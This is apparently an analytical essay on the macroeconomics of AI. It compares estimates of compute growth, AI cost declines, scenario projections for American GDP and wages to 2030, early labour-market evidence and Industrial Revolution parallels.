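Counting operations also misses some of the progress. A chip running an AI model often waits for data from memory, so faster memory can help more than faster arithmetic. In *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, Li finds that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while the number of 8-bit operations per second grew only 2.6-fold.

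Estimates of algorithmic progress vary more. Korinek uses 2.5-fold a year in his Bank of England slides, while Ho and colleagues estimate about sixfold in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (December 2025). In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026), Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, attributes most of the recent growth in model capabilities to algorithms. He also discloses that Anthropic trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026 with fewer than 10^26 operations.

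Thompson and colleagues attribute most of the gain between 2014 and 2023 to larger spending on compute. Both accounts could be right, since they cover different periods. Kaplan can see training data that outsiders can't, but he describes only one company. He still considers compute perhaps the most important resource for AI research, so a shortage of chips could slow progress in algorithms too.

Spending has been the main source of growth in physical compute, and it cannot keep growing at this rate for long. Epoch AI reports that investment in computing infrastructure reached 1.4 per cent of American GDP in early 2026, double its earlier share. If it grew 2.4-fold a year, it would take about a fifth of GDP after three years and all of it after five. The research firm IDC forecasts that world investment in AI infrastructure will rise from $318 billion in 2025 to more than $1 trillion by 2029,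 or about a third each year, according to the newsletter *Weekly*.

Once spending on compute grows no faster than the economy, compute can outgrow output only if a dollar buys more of it. With 2 per cent economic growth and 30 per cent more compute per dollar each year, compute would grow by about 33 per cent a year and double every two and a half years. If compute per dollar rose by only 8 per cent a year, compute would double every seven years. Compute would grow faster than this if AI sped up economic growth, because spending on chips would then speed up as well. That feedback is central to Korinek's account but missing from Restrepo's. Thompson and colleagues urge future work to model how the economy produces compute.

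### When is a feasible task cheap enough to automate?

Thompson and colleagues also warn that compute could stop growing if automation gets cheaper only slowly, because firms would have little reason to buy more. The computer-vision study they cite found that people would remain cheaper than automation for decades, assuming that the cost of automation would at most halve each year.

The price of a given level of AI performance has fallen much faster than that. In *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, Roodman and Bye (2026) tracked the lowest cost of reaching given scores on five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games, and found that it fell 13-fold a year. OpenAI's o3 model could score 75 per cent on a test of PhD-level science for about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna matched that score for 0.04 cents a question.

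Suppose that automating a task costs 1,000 times as much as paying a worker. If the cost halves every year, the machine becomes cheaper after ten years, but if it falls 13-fold a year, the wait is under three years. Roodman and Bye find that the decline slows with time, so the wait could be longer. The price of a new level of performance falls 75-fold a year at first, but only 4.7-fold a year two years later. At the slower rate, the machine would take four and a half years to become cheaper than the worker.

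Other estimates vary widely. *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites one study in which prices fell between 10-fold and 1,000-fold a year, depending on the level of performance, and another in which they fell 24.5-fold on one mathematics test but only 3.2-fold on a second. In a comment on Roodman and Bye's article, Nils Lehr points out that AI companies lose money, so investors may be paying for some of the decline. But a steady subsidy would lower prices without making them fall faster, so the subsidy would have to grow enormously to explain a 13-fold fall every year.

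More seriously, benchmark prices cover only the model's answers. A firm that automates factory inspection also has to install cameras, connect the system to its machines and pay someone to check the results. These costs probably fall much more slowly than the price of an answer. Roodman and Bye's result is therefore strong evidence against a long wait to automate office tasks that a model can do alone, but it provides little evidence about most physical work.

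### Comparing computers with brains

Restrepo illustrates how far labour's share could fall by comparing computers with human brains. He puts the world's computing capacity at 10^21 operations per second. His range for a single brain is 10^16 to 10^18 in one passage and 10^15 to 10^18 in another. At 10^16 each, eight billion brains would perform 8 × 10^25 operations per second, 80,000 times as many as the computers. Computing capacity would have to double about 16 times to match that.

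His figure for computers is an estimate for AI chips in early 2023. The next table repeats the comparison with the stock of March 2026, and assumes that compute doubles every nine months and compute per watt every two years. (Compute per watt at the largest sites has improved at about this rate, since Epoch AI finds that their record for compute doubles every seven months and their record for power every ten.)

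| Operations per second per brain | Doublings from Restrepo's 10^21 | Doublings from the 2026 stock | Years from March 2026 | Electricity needed by then |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^15 | 13 | 7.6 | 6 | 600 gigawatts |
| 10^16 | 16 | 11 | 8 | 2,600 gigawatts |
| 10^18 | 23 | 17.6 | 13 | 47,000 gigawatts |

The world's power stations now produce about 3,500 gigawatts on average. At 10^16 operations per brain, computers would need three-quarters of that to match everybody's brains, and at 10^18 they would need 13 times as much. If the higher estimates are right, compute growing on its recent trend could run short of electricity before reaching Restrepo's limit.

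In Restrepo's model, labour's share of income can be no larger than the human share of all compute, with brains and computers measured in the same units. If each brain performs 10^16 operations per second, the human share is now 99.95 per cent, so the limit has no effect yet. The share would fall to half after 11 doublings of computer capacity and to 1 per cent after nearly seven more. Restrepo also cites a long-run maximum of 10^54 operations per second, so compute cannot grow without bound. If it kept doubling every nine months, it would reach that maximum in under 80 years. The maximum hardly matters for the labour share, which would be close to zero long before then.

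Brain operations are a poor measure of the compute that replaces a worker. Restrepo values a skill by the compute needed to do the work, and a computer need not imitate a brain to do it. A pocket calculator uses a tiny fraction of the brain's operations to replace somebody who does sums all day. For work that no algorithm can do yet, even a million times the brain's operations would not be enough. Estimates of the brain's operations also differ by a factor of a thousand, or about ten doublings.

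Hours matter too, because computers can run all week. Three billion people working 40 hours a week supply as many hours as about 700 million people working nonstop. Counting only working hours therefore reduces every row of the table by three and a half doublings.

Li and Bye (2026), in *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming*, base their estimate of how many AI agents could run at once on chip supply rather than on the brain. They use projected shipments of high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that AI chips need, to estimate how many chips manufacturers can make from 2025 to 2027, then calculate how many agents those chips could run. With the most capable models, the agents could work as many hours as 140 to 700 million full-time employees. With a cheaper model, DeepSeek V4 Pro, agents on the same chips could work as many hours as 8 billion full-time employees.

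The choice of model thus changes the answer at least elevenfold for the same hardware, so no single number of operations is equivalent to a worker. An hour of an agent's work is also not equivalent to an hour of a skilled person's. The agent may produce much more text or code, but Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports that when Epoch AI tried six leading models on its own work, none met its standard for employees. Li and Bye's method is still the better guide to how soon compute could replace people in office work, because it starts from models that already do some of that work.

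### What would become scarce next?

The supply of high-bandwidth memory now limits how many AI chips manufacturers can make. New factories can relieve such shortages, but they can take years to build. Supply has sometimes responded quickly. According to Epoch AI, Broadcom, which supplies Google's AI chips, doubled the compute it shipped between the second and third quarters of 2026, with about 65 per cent more chips, each about 20 per cent more powerful.

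Money could also become a limit. Epoch AI calculated in June that investment by five large technology companies would overtake the cash from their operations in the third quarter of 2026. They would then have to borrow, sell shares or use savings. A later Epoch AI study of Anthropic concluded that financing was unlikely to be the immediate obstacle. Lenders and shareholders will keep funding this investment only if they expect AI revenue to grow enough.

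Electricity still makes up only 5 per cent of spending on compute in Korinek and McKelvey's figures, so doubling its price would make compute about 5 per cent more expensive. AI companies can easily outbid most other users for power. They are more likely to be held back by the time it takes to build power stations and transmission lines.

At a much larger scale, land could limit the supply of electricity. A solar farm yields roughly 10 watts per square metre on average, so 2,600 gigawatts would cover slightly more land than the United Kingdom. The 47,000 gigawatts in the last row of the table would cover more than the European Union. Nuclear power would need far less land. Minerals are harder to assess, and Thompson and colleagues mention rare earths without estimating when they would run short. Korinek and Suh's extension with a fixed input shows how much a lasting shortage of any essential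 resource could matter.

### Does compute earn a scarcity rent?

A scarcity rent is what an owner earns from an asset beyond the cost of building and running it, where that cost includes a normal return on the money invested. Restrepo is right to treat compute as the scarce input if it earns a lasting rent, but Korinek's description fits better if builders can remove the rent by adding more compute.

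Published figures give a rough estimate of what computing power costs to build and rent. Epoch AI puts the capital cost of a large data centre in New Carlisle, Indiana, at $35 billion for computing power equal to 700,000 H100s, or $50,000 per H100-equivalent. Korinek and McKelvey's figures for 2025 imply that one H100-equivalent rents for about $20,500 a year, or $2.30 an hour, if they are counting chips that run all year. Electricity accounts for about $1,100 of the annual rent.

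If the equipment lasts five years and investors want a 10 per cent return, the owner needs $15,000 a year plus electricity, or $16,100 in total, which leaves a rent of $4,400. If the equipment lasts only three years, the owner needs about $22,800 a year and loses money. Nobody yet knows how long these chips will stay useful, so the figures are consistent with a modest rent or none, but not with a large one unless prices have risen a great deal since.

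The price of renting compute may have risen somewhat. Korinek and McKelvey hold the rental price of each type of chip constant, which hides any change in scarcity, but they mention that compute has been getting more expensive. Sevilla (2026), in *Is a compute crunch coming?*, finds that demand for AI output appears to be growing much faster than the capacity to supply it. Li and Bye see a risk that supply will instead outgrow demand. If a fifth of the compute they project served paying customers at current prices, AI companies would earn $2.6 to $5.3 trillion a year, but on the recent trend, revenue would reach only about $1 trillion by the end of 2027. Prices would have to fall, or many chips would stand idle.

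Even if the data centre's owner earns only a normal return, companies further up the supply chain could be earning rents. The $50,000 includes what Nvidia and memory makers charge, which may be well above their costs. Nvidia's revenue from data centres rose from $15 billion in its 2023 fiscal year to $115 billion two years later, according to Epoch AI. High profits have already encouraged Google and Amazon to design their own chips. But large companies may be able to keep prices up by limiting competition, even if anyone could in principle build more compute. Epoch AI reports that five of them owned 71 per cent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63 per cent in early 2024.

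The same numbers raise a problem for Korinek's side. In his simulations with Suh, a unit of capital produces 0.5 units of output a year and loses 10 per cent of its value, so growth is 18 per cent when households invest 56 per cent of output. The data centre earns about 0.39 of its cost each year after electricity, and loses 20 per cent of its value a year if it lasts five years. At the same rate of investment, growth would be about 2 per cent. Compute may earn much more once it can do all work, and cheaper chips would add to growth, but the economy would still have to spend a great deal on replacing equipment that wears out this quickly.

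Finally, suppose data centres cost half as much to make, but nobody can add more electricity. The equipment would need to earn only $7,500 a year. If an H100-equivalent still rented for $20,500, data-centre owners would bid up the price of electricity until they were paying the remaining $13,000 for it, about 12 times what they pay now. Compute would still limit output, but the rent would go to the owners of power stations.

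## What do numerical projections say, and what do the data show so far?

Published estimates of how much AI will add to growth differ more than a hundredfold. Daron Acemoglu expects AI to add about 0.1 percentage points a year over the next few years, while Epoch AI has suggested that growth could exceed 20 per cent a year under certain conditions, as *If AI lifts off, will living standards follow?* (2025) notes. Most of the gap comes from different assumptions about how much work AI will do, how much it will save on that work, and how quickly both will increase.

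### Acemoglu's multiplication

*The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (Acemoglu, 2024) uses Hulten's theorem, which implies that if a task makes up 1 per cent of the economy's costs and becomes 10 per cent cheaper, total factor productivity rises by about 0.1 per cent. The effect of AI on productivity is then roughly the share of work it does multiplied by the average cost saving.

Acemoglu puts about 20 per cent of American work tasks within reach of AI, and assumes that firms can profitably automate 23 per cent of those within ten years. That makes 4.6 per cent of all tasks. AI cuts the labour cost of these tasks by about 27 per cent, and labour is a little over half of their total cost. The gain in productivity over the whole decade is therefore

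0.20 × 0.23 × 0.27 × 0.55 ≈ 0.7 per cent.

He lowers it further because he expects the later tasks to be harder for AI to learn.

The multiplication is sound, but two of the inputs are out of date. The 23 per cent comes from a study of computer vision, and the 27 per cent from trials with early language models. AI has since become so much cheaper that 23 per cent now looks too low. The formula also leaves out new products and faster research.

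Central banks and investment banks have mostly published higher figures. The European Central Bank's vice-president, Boris Vujčić, thinks rapid adoption could add up to 0.4 percentage points a year to productivity growth in the euro area, according to Business AM's *Snellere invoering van AI kan productiviteit in de eurozone fors verhogen* (2026). Goldman Sachs estimated 1.5 points in 2023, according to a table in Cunningham's *Forecasts of AI & Economic Growth* (2025).

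### Three scenarios for 2030

In a paper published by the Anthropic Institute in September 2026, Korinek and colleagues use the same multiplication to compare three possible paths for the American economy up to 2030. They call the paths scenarios rather than predictions and attach no probabilities to them.

Their version of the task model has σ = 0.5 between tasks. AI spreads through it one performance of a task at a time, so a firm may review one contract with AI and the next without. To a first approximation,

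rise in total factor productivity ≈ 0.6 × m × d × a

where 0.6 is the labour share, m is the fraction of people's tasks that AI can affect, d is the fraction of those tasks on which people actually use it, and a is the productivity gain each time they do, in logarithms. (A gain of 0.30 makes the work 35 per cent more productive and cuts its cost by 26 per cent.)

| Input | Mid-2026 | Modest, 2030 | Substantial, 2030 | Extreme, 2030 |
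|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks AI can affect (m) | 14% | 20% | 30% | 50% |
| Use of AI on those tasks (d) | 10% | 20% | 40% | 60% |
| Work done with AI (m × d) | 1.4% | 4% | 12% | 30% |
| Productivity gain (a) | 0.30 to 0.45 | 0.30 | 0.45 | 0.80 |
| AI works alone rather than assisting | – | 50% | 75% | 90% |
| New human tasks per task automated | – | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0 |

The modest scenario gives 0.6 × 0.04 × 0.30, or 0.7 per cent. This matches Acemoglu's figure, but is reached by 2030 instead of after a decade. The extreme scenario gives 14 per cent, twenty times as much, because AI does 7.5 times as much work and each use brings a gain 2.7 times as large.

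Korinek and colleagues estimate the 2026 value of m from records of how people use Claude at work. For the 2026 value of d, they start from Census Bureau surveys, in which 18 per cent of firms used AI in late 2025, and lower that figure because those firms use AI for only some of their work. The 2030 values are assumptions. To reach them, the share of work done with AI would have to multiply by 1.35 each year in the modest scenario, 1.85 in the substantial one and 2.4 in the extreme one.

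| Result in 2030 | No AI | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDP compared with no AI | – | +1.6% | +8.3% | +32.4% |
| GDP growth per year | 2.0% | 2.4% | 5.4% | 15.4% |
| Capital stock compared with no AI | – | +2.3% | +13.8% | +56.3% |
| Labour share | 60.0% | 59.4% | 56.1% | 45.2% |
| Average wage compared with no AI | – | +0.7% | +2.1% | +9.7% |
| Wage in cognitive jobs | – | +0.4% | −0.3% | −11.5% |
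| Wage in other jobs | – | +1.1% | +5.9% | +33.6% |
| Unemployment | 3.8% | 3.9% | 4.6% | 11.9% |

Growth of 15 per cent could not last in this model. AI affects only cognitive work, which occupies 62 per cent of workers, and growth would slow as AI took over the last of it.

### Who gets the extra output in the extreme scenario?

Workers as a group get almost none of the extra output. Output is 1.32 times what it would be without AI, but workers' share of it falls from 0.60 to 0.45, so their total income is about the same (0.45 × 1.32 ≈ 0.60). The average wage rises by 9.7 per cent, but the proportion of the labour force with a job falls from 96 to 88 per cent, which cancels the gain. Capital income is 81 per cent higher.

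Managers, professionals, and sales and office staff, whom the paper groups as cognitive workers, earn 31 per cent less in total. Everyone else gains nearly the same amount, because their work now limits output. Demand for it rises as output grows, and software engineers cannot quickly become electricians to meet it. In the extreme scenario, Korinek and colleagues assume that a displaced cognitive worker's search for other kinds of work is 4 per cent as effective as a search within cognitive jobs. A transfer of about 9 per cent of GDP would restore the cognitive workers' income.

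The split between lower wages and unemployment depends on how fast wages adjust. If they adjusted immediately, cognitive wages would end up 42 per cent lower, but only 2.6 per cent of cognitive workers would be unemployed instead of 17.9 per cent.

The projected gain for manual workers depends on leaving out robots, which is largely why Korinek and colleagues end their projections at 2030. If capable robots arrived soon after that, as Bayesian Investor expects, electricians could lose their advantage within a few years of gaining it.

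### How quickly can the economy add capital?

The average wage also depends on how much more capital people supply when its rental price rises. In the main results, a 1 per cent rise in that price increases the supply by 3 per cent. Korinek and colleagues also try other values for the extreme scenario.

| Extra capital for each 1% rise in its rental price | GDP | Average wage | Labour share |
|---|---|---|---|
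| 1% | +21.3% | −9.2% | 41.2% |
| 3% | +32.4% | +9.7% | 45.2% |
| 6% | +37.2% | +18.3% | 46.9% |
| No limit | +43.3% | +30.1% | 49.1% |

The last row resembles Korinek's long-run view of capital. In the first row, machines stay scarce for longer, so their owners collect the gains and the average wage falls. The model cannot fully represent Restrepo's view because it doesn't distinguish compute from other capital, so chips cannot be scarce while offices and lorries remain plentiful.

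The main results seem to rest on optimistic assumptions about capital. Without AI, the American capital stock in 2030 would be worth about 3.5 times GDP, or $117 trillion. Making it 56 per cent larger would take another $66 trillion on top of ordinary investment, or roughly half of the economy's output between mid-2026 and 2030. Less would be enough if most of it were compute. On the earlier data-centre figures, a year's rent on compute is about 41 per cent of its price, compared with 11.5 per cent for capital in the model, so about $20 trillion of compute could earn as much as the extra $66 trillion. But IDC expects world investment in AI infrastructure to pass $1 trillion a year by 2029, which is far too little to reach $20 trillion by 2030.

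Korinek and colleagues acknowledge that their value is higher than five years of saving at historical rates would imply. They chose it because companies can build compute in a year or two and raise money for it worldwide. Even so, if AI advanced at the extreme pace, average wages seem at least as likely to fall as to rise by the 9.7 per cent projected.

### Why research adds so little

By 2030, AI has raised the stock of ideas by only 0.6 per cent in the extreme scenario. In the model, the share of GDP spent on research is the same with or without AI, so 32 per cent more GDP pays for 32 per cent more research. Ideas then grow by about 2 per cent a year instead of 1.67, which makes little difference in so short a time. Because ideas get harder to find, even a permanent increase in research of this size would eventually raise the stock of ideas by only 10 per cent.

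New ideas also don't improve AI in this model. To represent AI speeding up its own development, the user has to choose a higher a. This excludes the feedback that makes growth explosive in Korinek's work with Davidson, and Korinek and colleagues say their innovation effect is probably a lower bound. It also means that the 15 per cent growth in the extreme scenario comes almost entirely from AI doing existing work and firms investing in more capital.

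### What the public and the reviewers think

For the same paper, the polling company Morning Consult surveyed 10,980 American adults in August 2026. Respondents predicted when AI would match a skilled professional at each of eight tasks, how widely people would use it, how much time it would save, whether it would work alone, and how long displaced workers would take to find a new kind of job.

The median respondent expects AI to be able to do six of the eight tasks by 2030, but expects people to use it for only 40 per cent of what it can do. Given the respondents' answers, the model projects a median GDP gain of 8.6 per cent and unemployment of 4.6 per cent, close to the substantial scenario. Opinions vary widely, with 39 per cent expecting AI to make a Nobel-level discovery by 2030 and 40 per cent saying it never will. About 30 per cent think AI will save no time, even on tasks that suit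 it.

These results show the growth that a given set of beliefs implies, and are not evidence about what AI will do. Only 3,259 people answered all five questions, and the calculation assumes that AI able to do all eight tasks could do 95 per cent of knowledge work.

Anthropic's *What will our economic future look like?*, a website that lets readers enter their own assumptions, puts American GDP in 2030 at $34.1 trillion, $36.3 trillion and $44.4 trillion in its three scenarios, in 2025 prices. In October the Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark said at the IMF and World Bank meetings that AI could raise American output to $44 trillion by 2030, according to International Business Times' *Anthropic Co-Founder Claims AI Could Add Trillions To U.S. GDP* (2026). That figure matches the extreme scenario. Some of the economists who reviewed the model considered that scenario more of a thought experiment.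 Others thought that the modest scenario understated effects already visible in the data, or that the model underestimated how much AI could speed up technical progress.

### A model in which investors choose how much compute to build

Epoch AI's GATE model derives the pace of automation from investment. Spending on chips and on hardware and software research determines how much effective compute the economy has. The compute used for training determines which tasks AI can do, and the remaining compute runs AI workers on those tasks. The extra output then pays for the next round of investment.

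Epoch AI's *AI and explosive growth redux* reports that, with the default settings, growth can exceed 20 per cent a year once AI has automated 30 per cent of tasks. Growth above 30 per cent a year requires AI to automate between 50 and 70 per cent of tasks.

Korinek and colleagues get 15 per cent growth when AI is involved in 30 per cent of work, so the two models give fairly similar growth for the same amount of automation. Part of the remaining difference comes from what happens to displaced workers, who by default find new work immediately in GATE but often become unemployed in the extreme scenario.

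The projections differ much more about timing. GATE's default settings produce growth of 23 per cent in 2027, which Epoch AI itself considers extremely unlikely. Investors in the model know in advance how valuable automation will be and spend accordingly, whereas real investors are uncertain. An optional setting adds this uncertainty and slows growth. The default forecast is therefore a poor guide to dates, but the model does show why investment matters so much, since the same technology would transform the economy years earlier if investors were sure it would work.

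| Source | Work done by AI | When | Effect on growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu | 4.6% | After ten years | About 0.1 points a year |
| Korinek and colleagues, modest | 4% | 2030 | 0.4 points in 2030 |
| Korinek and colleagues, substantial | 12% | 2030 | 3.4 points in 2030 |
| Korinek and colleagues, extreme | 30% | 2030 | 13.4 points in 2030 |
| GATE, default settings | 30% | Depends on investment | Growth above 20% a year |

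### The case for 4 to 5 per cent

Economists who expect AI to become extremely capable can still doubt that it will cause double-digit growth soon. In *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, Ben Moll and Alex Imas (2026) write that growth above 10 per cent in the next 10 to 15 years is extremely unlikely and that 4 to 5 per cent is a much more reasonable baseline. Moll is a professor at the London School of Economics, and Imas is director of AGI economics at Google DeepMind. They write that the views are their own.

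They first suggest thinking about levels instead of growth rates. An economy that doubles in 15 years grows by an average of 4.7 per cent a year, while growth of 16.6 per cent a year would make it ten times as large in 15 years and a hundred times as large in 30. Growth also takes time to accelerate. If it stayed at 2 per cent for the first five years, it would have to average 6.1 per cent over the next ten for the economy to double in 15 years.

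People's sense that a tenfold increase is implausible is a useful check on careless extrapolation, but it is weak evidence about AI because it comes from living with growth of about 2 per cent. China's economy grew about 10 per cent a year for three decades after 1980, which made it some 17 times as large. China was catching up with technology that other countries already had, so its record shows that people can build and adopt technology at that speed, but it doesn't show that the richest economies can do the same.

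Moll and Imas agree that standard growth theory allows an explosion. They think it would require five assumptions to hold together:

- automation is fast and reaches the whole economy
- people go on spending heavily on what machines produce
- someone buys the extra output, and firms invest to make it
- AI-driven cyberattacks do not destroy much of the gain
- automated research makes technology grow explosively

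The second obstacle is the most convincing. It covers messy jobs, scarce materials and services that people want from other people, any of which could become a weak link. The fifth does not seem necessary, since the extreme scenario reaches 15 per cent with almost no help from research. That scenario also includes no automation of physical work. A year or two of double-digit growth may therefore need less than Moll and Imas suppose, though decades of it would probably need most of what they list.

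The assumptions are also not independent. AI able to automate research would probably help to design robots and find substitutes for scarce materials, so the probability that all five hold is higher than the product of their individual probabilities. An earlier essay, *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, raises a more general objection to forecasts based on the past. A model calibrated on 40 years of data assumes that the way research produces ideas is fixed, but AI may be changing it. This objection doesn't support any particular higher number, though, and power stations and factories would still be slow to build.

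Moll and Imas have bet that American GDP per person will grow by less than 15 per cent in every year through 2033. A year of 12 per cent growth would contradict their argument but not lose them the bet. They would narrowly lose under the extreme scenario. Their baseline implies two to three extra percentage points of growth a year, at least twenty times what Acemoglu expects.

### The American economy in 2026

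None of the three scenarios predicts a large effect yet. If AI does 1.4 per cent of the work, the formula gives a total gain in productivity of about 0.3 per cent, which is too small to see in national statistics. The scenarios differ mostly after 2027.

Output per hour in American business grew by about 2 per cent a year between late 2019 and 2025, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics. That is faster than the 1.5 per cent a year from 2007 to 2019, but about the same as the average since 1947.

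AI's effect on investment is easier to see. Kristalina Georgieva, the head of the IMF, says that spending on AI is keeping world growth near 3 per cent (Stan, 2026, *IMF says AI investment is keeping global growth near 3%*). Making chips and building data centres would add to GDP even if nobody found the computers useful. Korinek and colleagues leave this effect out of their model.

Labour's share of American income fell to a record low of 53 per cent in the second quarter of 2026, according to Axios' *New research sketches out how AI might reshape the economy*. This figure is not comparable with the 60 per cent in the scenarios, because measures of the labour share count different things. AI can explain little of the fall. Even under the extreme scenario's assumptions about automation, AI use in mid-2026 would lower the share by less than one percentage point. The share had also already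 dropped by nine points between 2000 and 2023 in Jones and Tonetti's data.

The clearest sign that AI is affecting jobs is among young workers. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (2025), Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen used payroll records to follow employment after late 2022. Employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the occupations most exposed to AI fell by about 13 per cent relative to less exposed occupations, while older workers in the same jobs were largely unaffected. Pay changed much less than employment. Rising interest rates and the end of a hiring boom in technology may explain part of the fall, though the study compares workers within the same firms to account for company-wide shocks.

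Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard found that AI had almost no effect on earnings or hours in Denmark. They linked surveys of 25,000 workers in 11 occupations exposed to AI to official records, and could rule out average effects of more than one or two per cent. Their data end in 2024, before AI agents could do long tasks alone. The two studies can both be right, because a fall in hiring of beginners hardly changes the average for a whole occupation.

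### Nordhaus's tests for a singularity

William Nordhaus examined such data more systematically in *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (2021). He asked what the statistics should look like if computers and software were replacing other inputs and so putting growth on course to exceed 20 per cent a year. Most of the signs were missing, and the two that were present would take about a century to produce such growth at their past pace. The table gives his main tests with later evidence.

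| Sign of an approaching singularity | Nordhaus's finding | Later evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Spending shifts towards goods that computing makes cheap | No | Computers' share of business income had fallen to 3.0% in Jones and Tonetti's data |
| Productivity growth speeds up | No | About 2% a year up to 2025 |
| Capital's share of income rises | Yes, slowly | Labour share at a record low in 2026 |
| Information capital becomes a larger part of all capital | Yes, slowly | Investment in computing doubled its share of GDP, to 1.4%, by early 2026 |
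| Wage growth speeds up | No | Pay has lagged behind productivity, since the labour share fell |

The same two signs are still the only positive ones, and computing investment is now rising fast enough to make the old extrapolation of a century unreliable. Wage growth has not sped up, but this is weak evidence either way. It should speed up if people remain scarce while machines multiply, as Nordhaus assumed, but in Korinek and Suh's model wages collapse when machines can do enough of people's work. An explosion that began in AI research could also take years to show up in any of the five rows.

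### Why have capable agents changed so little?

Imas describes the broader economy as "almost remarkably unchanged" by the rapid improvement in AI agents. He and his Google DeepMind colleagues Andrew Koh and Shane Legg attribute this partly to the way organisations work. *Organizing Intelligence* (Imas, Koh and Legg, 2026) distinguishes competence, or skill at particular tasks, from coordination, the ability to work well with others.

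A team can be more competent than any of its members. In one example, a coder scores 9 at coding and 1 at writing, and a writer scores the reverse. A product needs both skills, and the weaker one holds it back, so each person alone has a combined competence of only 1.8. Together they average 5 at both skills and have a combined competence of 5. An AI that scored 3 at both would beat either person alone but not the pair, a difference that tests of one AI agent against one person don't measure. The AI could still win customers if it were cheap enough.

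Coordination determines how large a team can usefully become. In the example, output per member is

L · e^(1.75·n/(1+n)) · (1+n)^(c−1)

where L is competence, n is the number of members and c is coordination. The second term is the gain from dividing up the work, which levels off as the team grows. While c is below 1, the third term is a cost of working together that keeps rising. The best size for a team is 1.75/(1−c) − 1, which is 6 members when c is 0.75 and 174 when c is 0.99. Once c reaches 1, there is no best size, and a larger organisation always produces more per member.

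People stay below 1 because their attention is limited, they lose information when they hand over work, and they have their own careers to consider. Copies of one AI model could in principle share everything they know and pursue the same goal, but so far they have done this badly. Imas and colleagues cite tests in which teams of AI agents failed at 41 to 87 per cent of tasks, and others in which adding agents lowered performance on step-by-step planning by 39 to 70 per cent. Agents have improved a great deal since these 2025 studies, but OpenAI researchers who ran thousands of agents on open mathematical problems still found it hard to make them divide the work instead of each working alone.

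On this account, the economy could change suddenly when AI agents learn to coordinate, as very large, mostly-AI firms replace smaller human ones. The example suggests that firm size would change more than productivity. With c at 1.05, a firm with a million members would produce only about four times as much per member as a six-person team with equal competence and a c of 0.75. Imas and colleagues admit that the formula is somewhat ad hoc, and nobody has measured c for AI agents or for people.

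Low use explains the unchanged economy more simply, since AI that does 1.4 per cent of the work cannot have much effect on GDP. Poor coordination may be one reason use is low, along with cost, habit and mistrust, but the evidence does not yet show how much it matters. Imas also expects AI to affect wages before it affects employment or market structure. American payroll data so far suggest the opposite, with fewer jobs for young workers in occupations exposed to AI and little change in their pay.

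## What does the Industrial Revolution suggest about who gains and how soon?

Korinek describes three economic ages and treats the arrival of AGI as a second Industrial Revolution. The first ended an age in which scarce land limited output, and landowners became less important. Labour now limits output as land once did, so British history may give some idea of how soon growth will speed up, how soon workers will benefit and what happens to the income of an input that is no longer scarce.

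### How quickly did growth speed up?

British growth accelerated slowly. Crafts (2020), in *Slow Real Wage Growth During the Industrial Revolution*, puts it at 1.2 per cent a year from 1770 to 1800, 1.6 per cent from 1800 to 1830 and 2.3 per cent from 1830 to 1860. Much of this growth came from a growing workforce. Output per worker rose by only 16 per cent in the 50 years to 1820, a gain that takes seven or eight years at the modern American rate of 2 per cent.

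James Watt patented his improved steam engine in 1769, but steam added almost nothing to growth in his lifetime.

| Period | Steam's contribution to yearly growth in output per worker |
|---|---|
| 1760–1800 | 0.01 points |
| 1800–1830 | 0.02 points |
| 1830–1850 | 0.20 points |
| 1850–1870 | 0.41 points |
| 1870–1910 | 0.31 points |

Crafts (2003) explains in *Steam as a General Purpose Technology* that steam engines supplied no more power than water wheels until 1830 because the early engines burned too much coal. Watt's engine needed 12.5 pounds of coal for work that took 5 pounds in the mid-nineteenth century. Fuel efficiency thus improved 2.5-fold in about 80 years, whereas the price of a given level of AI performance has been falling 13-fold a year. Steam's long delay is therefore a poor basis for forecasting AI's.

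The slow start had another, more relevant cause, which is that rapid progress in a few industries could not do much for the whole economy. Even in 1851, textiles, metals and machine-making employed only 13 per cent of British workers, and most farms and services had hardly changed. Jones and Tonetti expect the same weak-link problem to slow AI.

Later technologies affected growth sooner. Electricity's main boost to American growth came about 40 years after the first commercial power stations opened. Computers and telecommunications were already adding 0.68 percentage points a year to growth between 1974 and 1990, more than steam ever did. The delays seem to be getting shorter, though three technologies are too few to establish a trend.

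Relative to GDP, investment in AI is similar in scale to British railway investment in the steam age. By 1855, British railways were worth 30 per cent of a year's GDP, and companies had built nearly all of them since 1830. That averages slightly more than 1 per cent of 1855 GDP a year, compared with the 1.4 per cent of American GDP that went into computing in early 2026. But AI chips may last only three to five years, whereas railway track lasts for decades, so the same rate of spending on chips builds up a much smaller stock of capital.

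### Can two million years of growth predict the next era?

*Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (Hanson 1998, revised 2000) goes much further back, describing the history of world output as three eras of steady growth.

| Era | Time for output to double | Growth in output during the era |
|---|---|---|
| Hunting | 224,000 years | About 480-fold |
| Farming | 909 years | About 190-fold |
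| Industry | 6.3 years | More than 590-fold so far |

Farming output grew about 250 times as fast as hunting output, and industrial output about 140 times as fast as farming output. If the next era brings a similar jump in the growth rate, world output will double every one to two and a half weeks. In the abstract of another version of the paper, Hanson says the data are only weak evidence for a doubling time measured in days.

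The forecast changes greatly with small changes in method. A second formula, which adds four growth processes, fits the data almost as well, with an average error of 1.8 per cent instead of 1.7. It gives a next doubling time of anywhere from three weeks to four years. The start date of the next era is even less certain. If the industrial era had multiplied output by as much as hunting or farming did, the next era would have begun in 1976 or 1996. Hanson tested both formulas on data up to 1900. The one with four processes predicted twentieth-century growth almost exactly, while the one he prefers predicted a 22-fold increase and the actual increase was 37-fold.

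Hanson's preferred formula has since overestimated growth. It implies that world output should now be growing by nearly 6 per cent a year and accelerating, but the actual rate is about 3 per cent.

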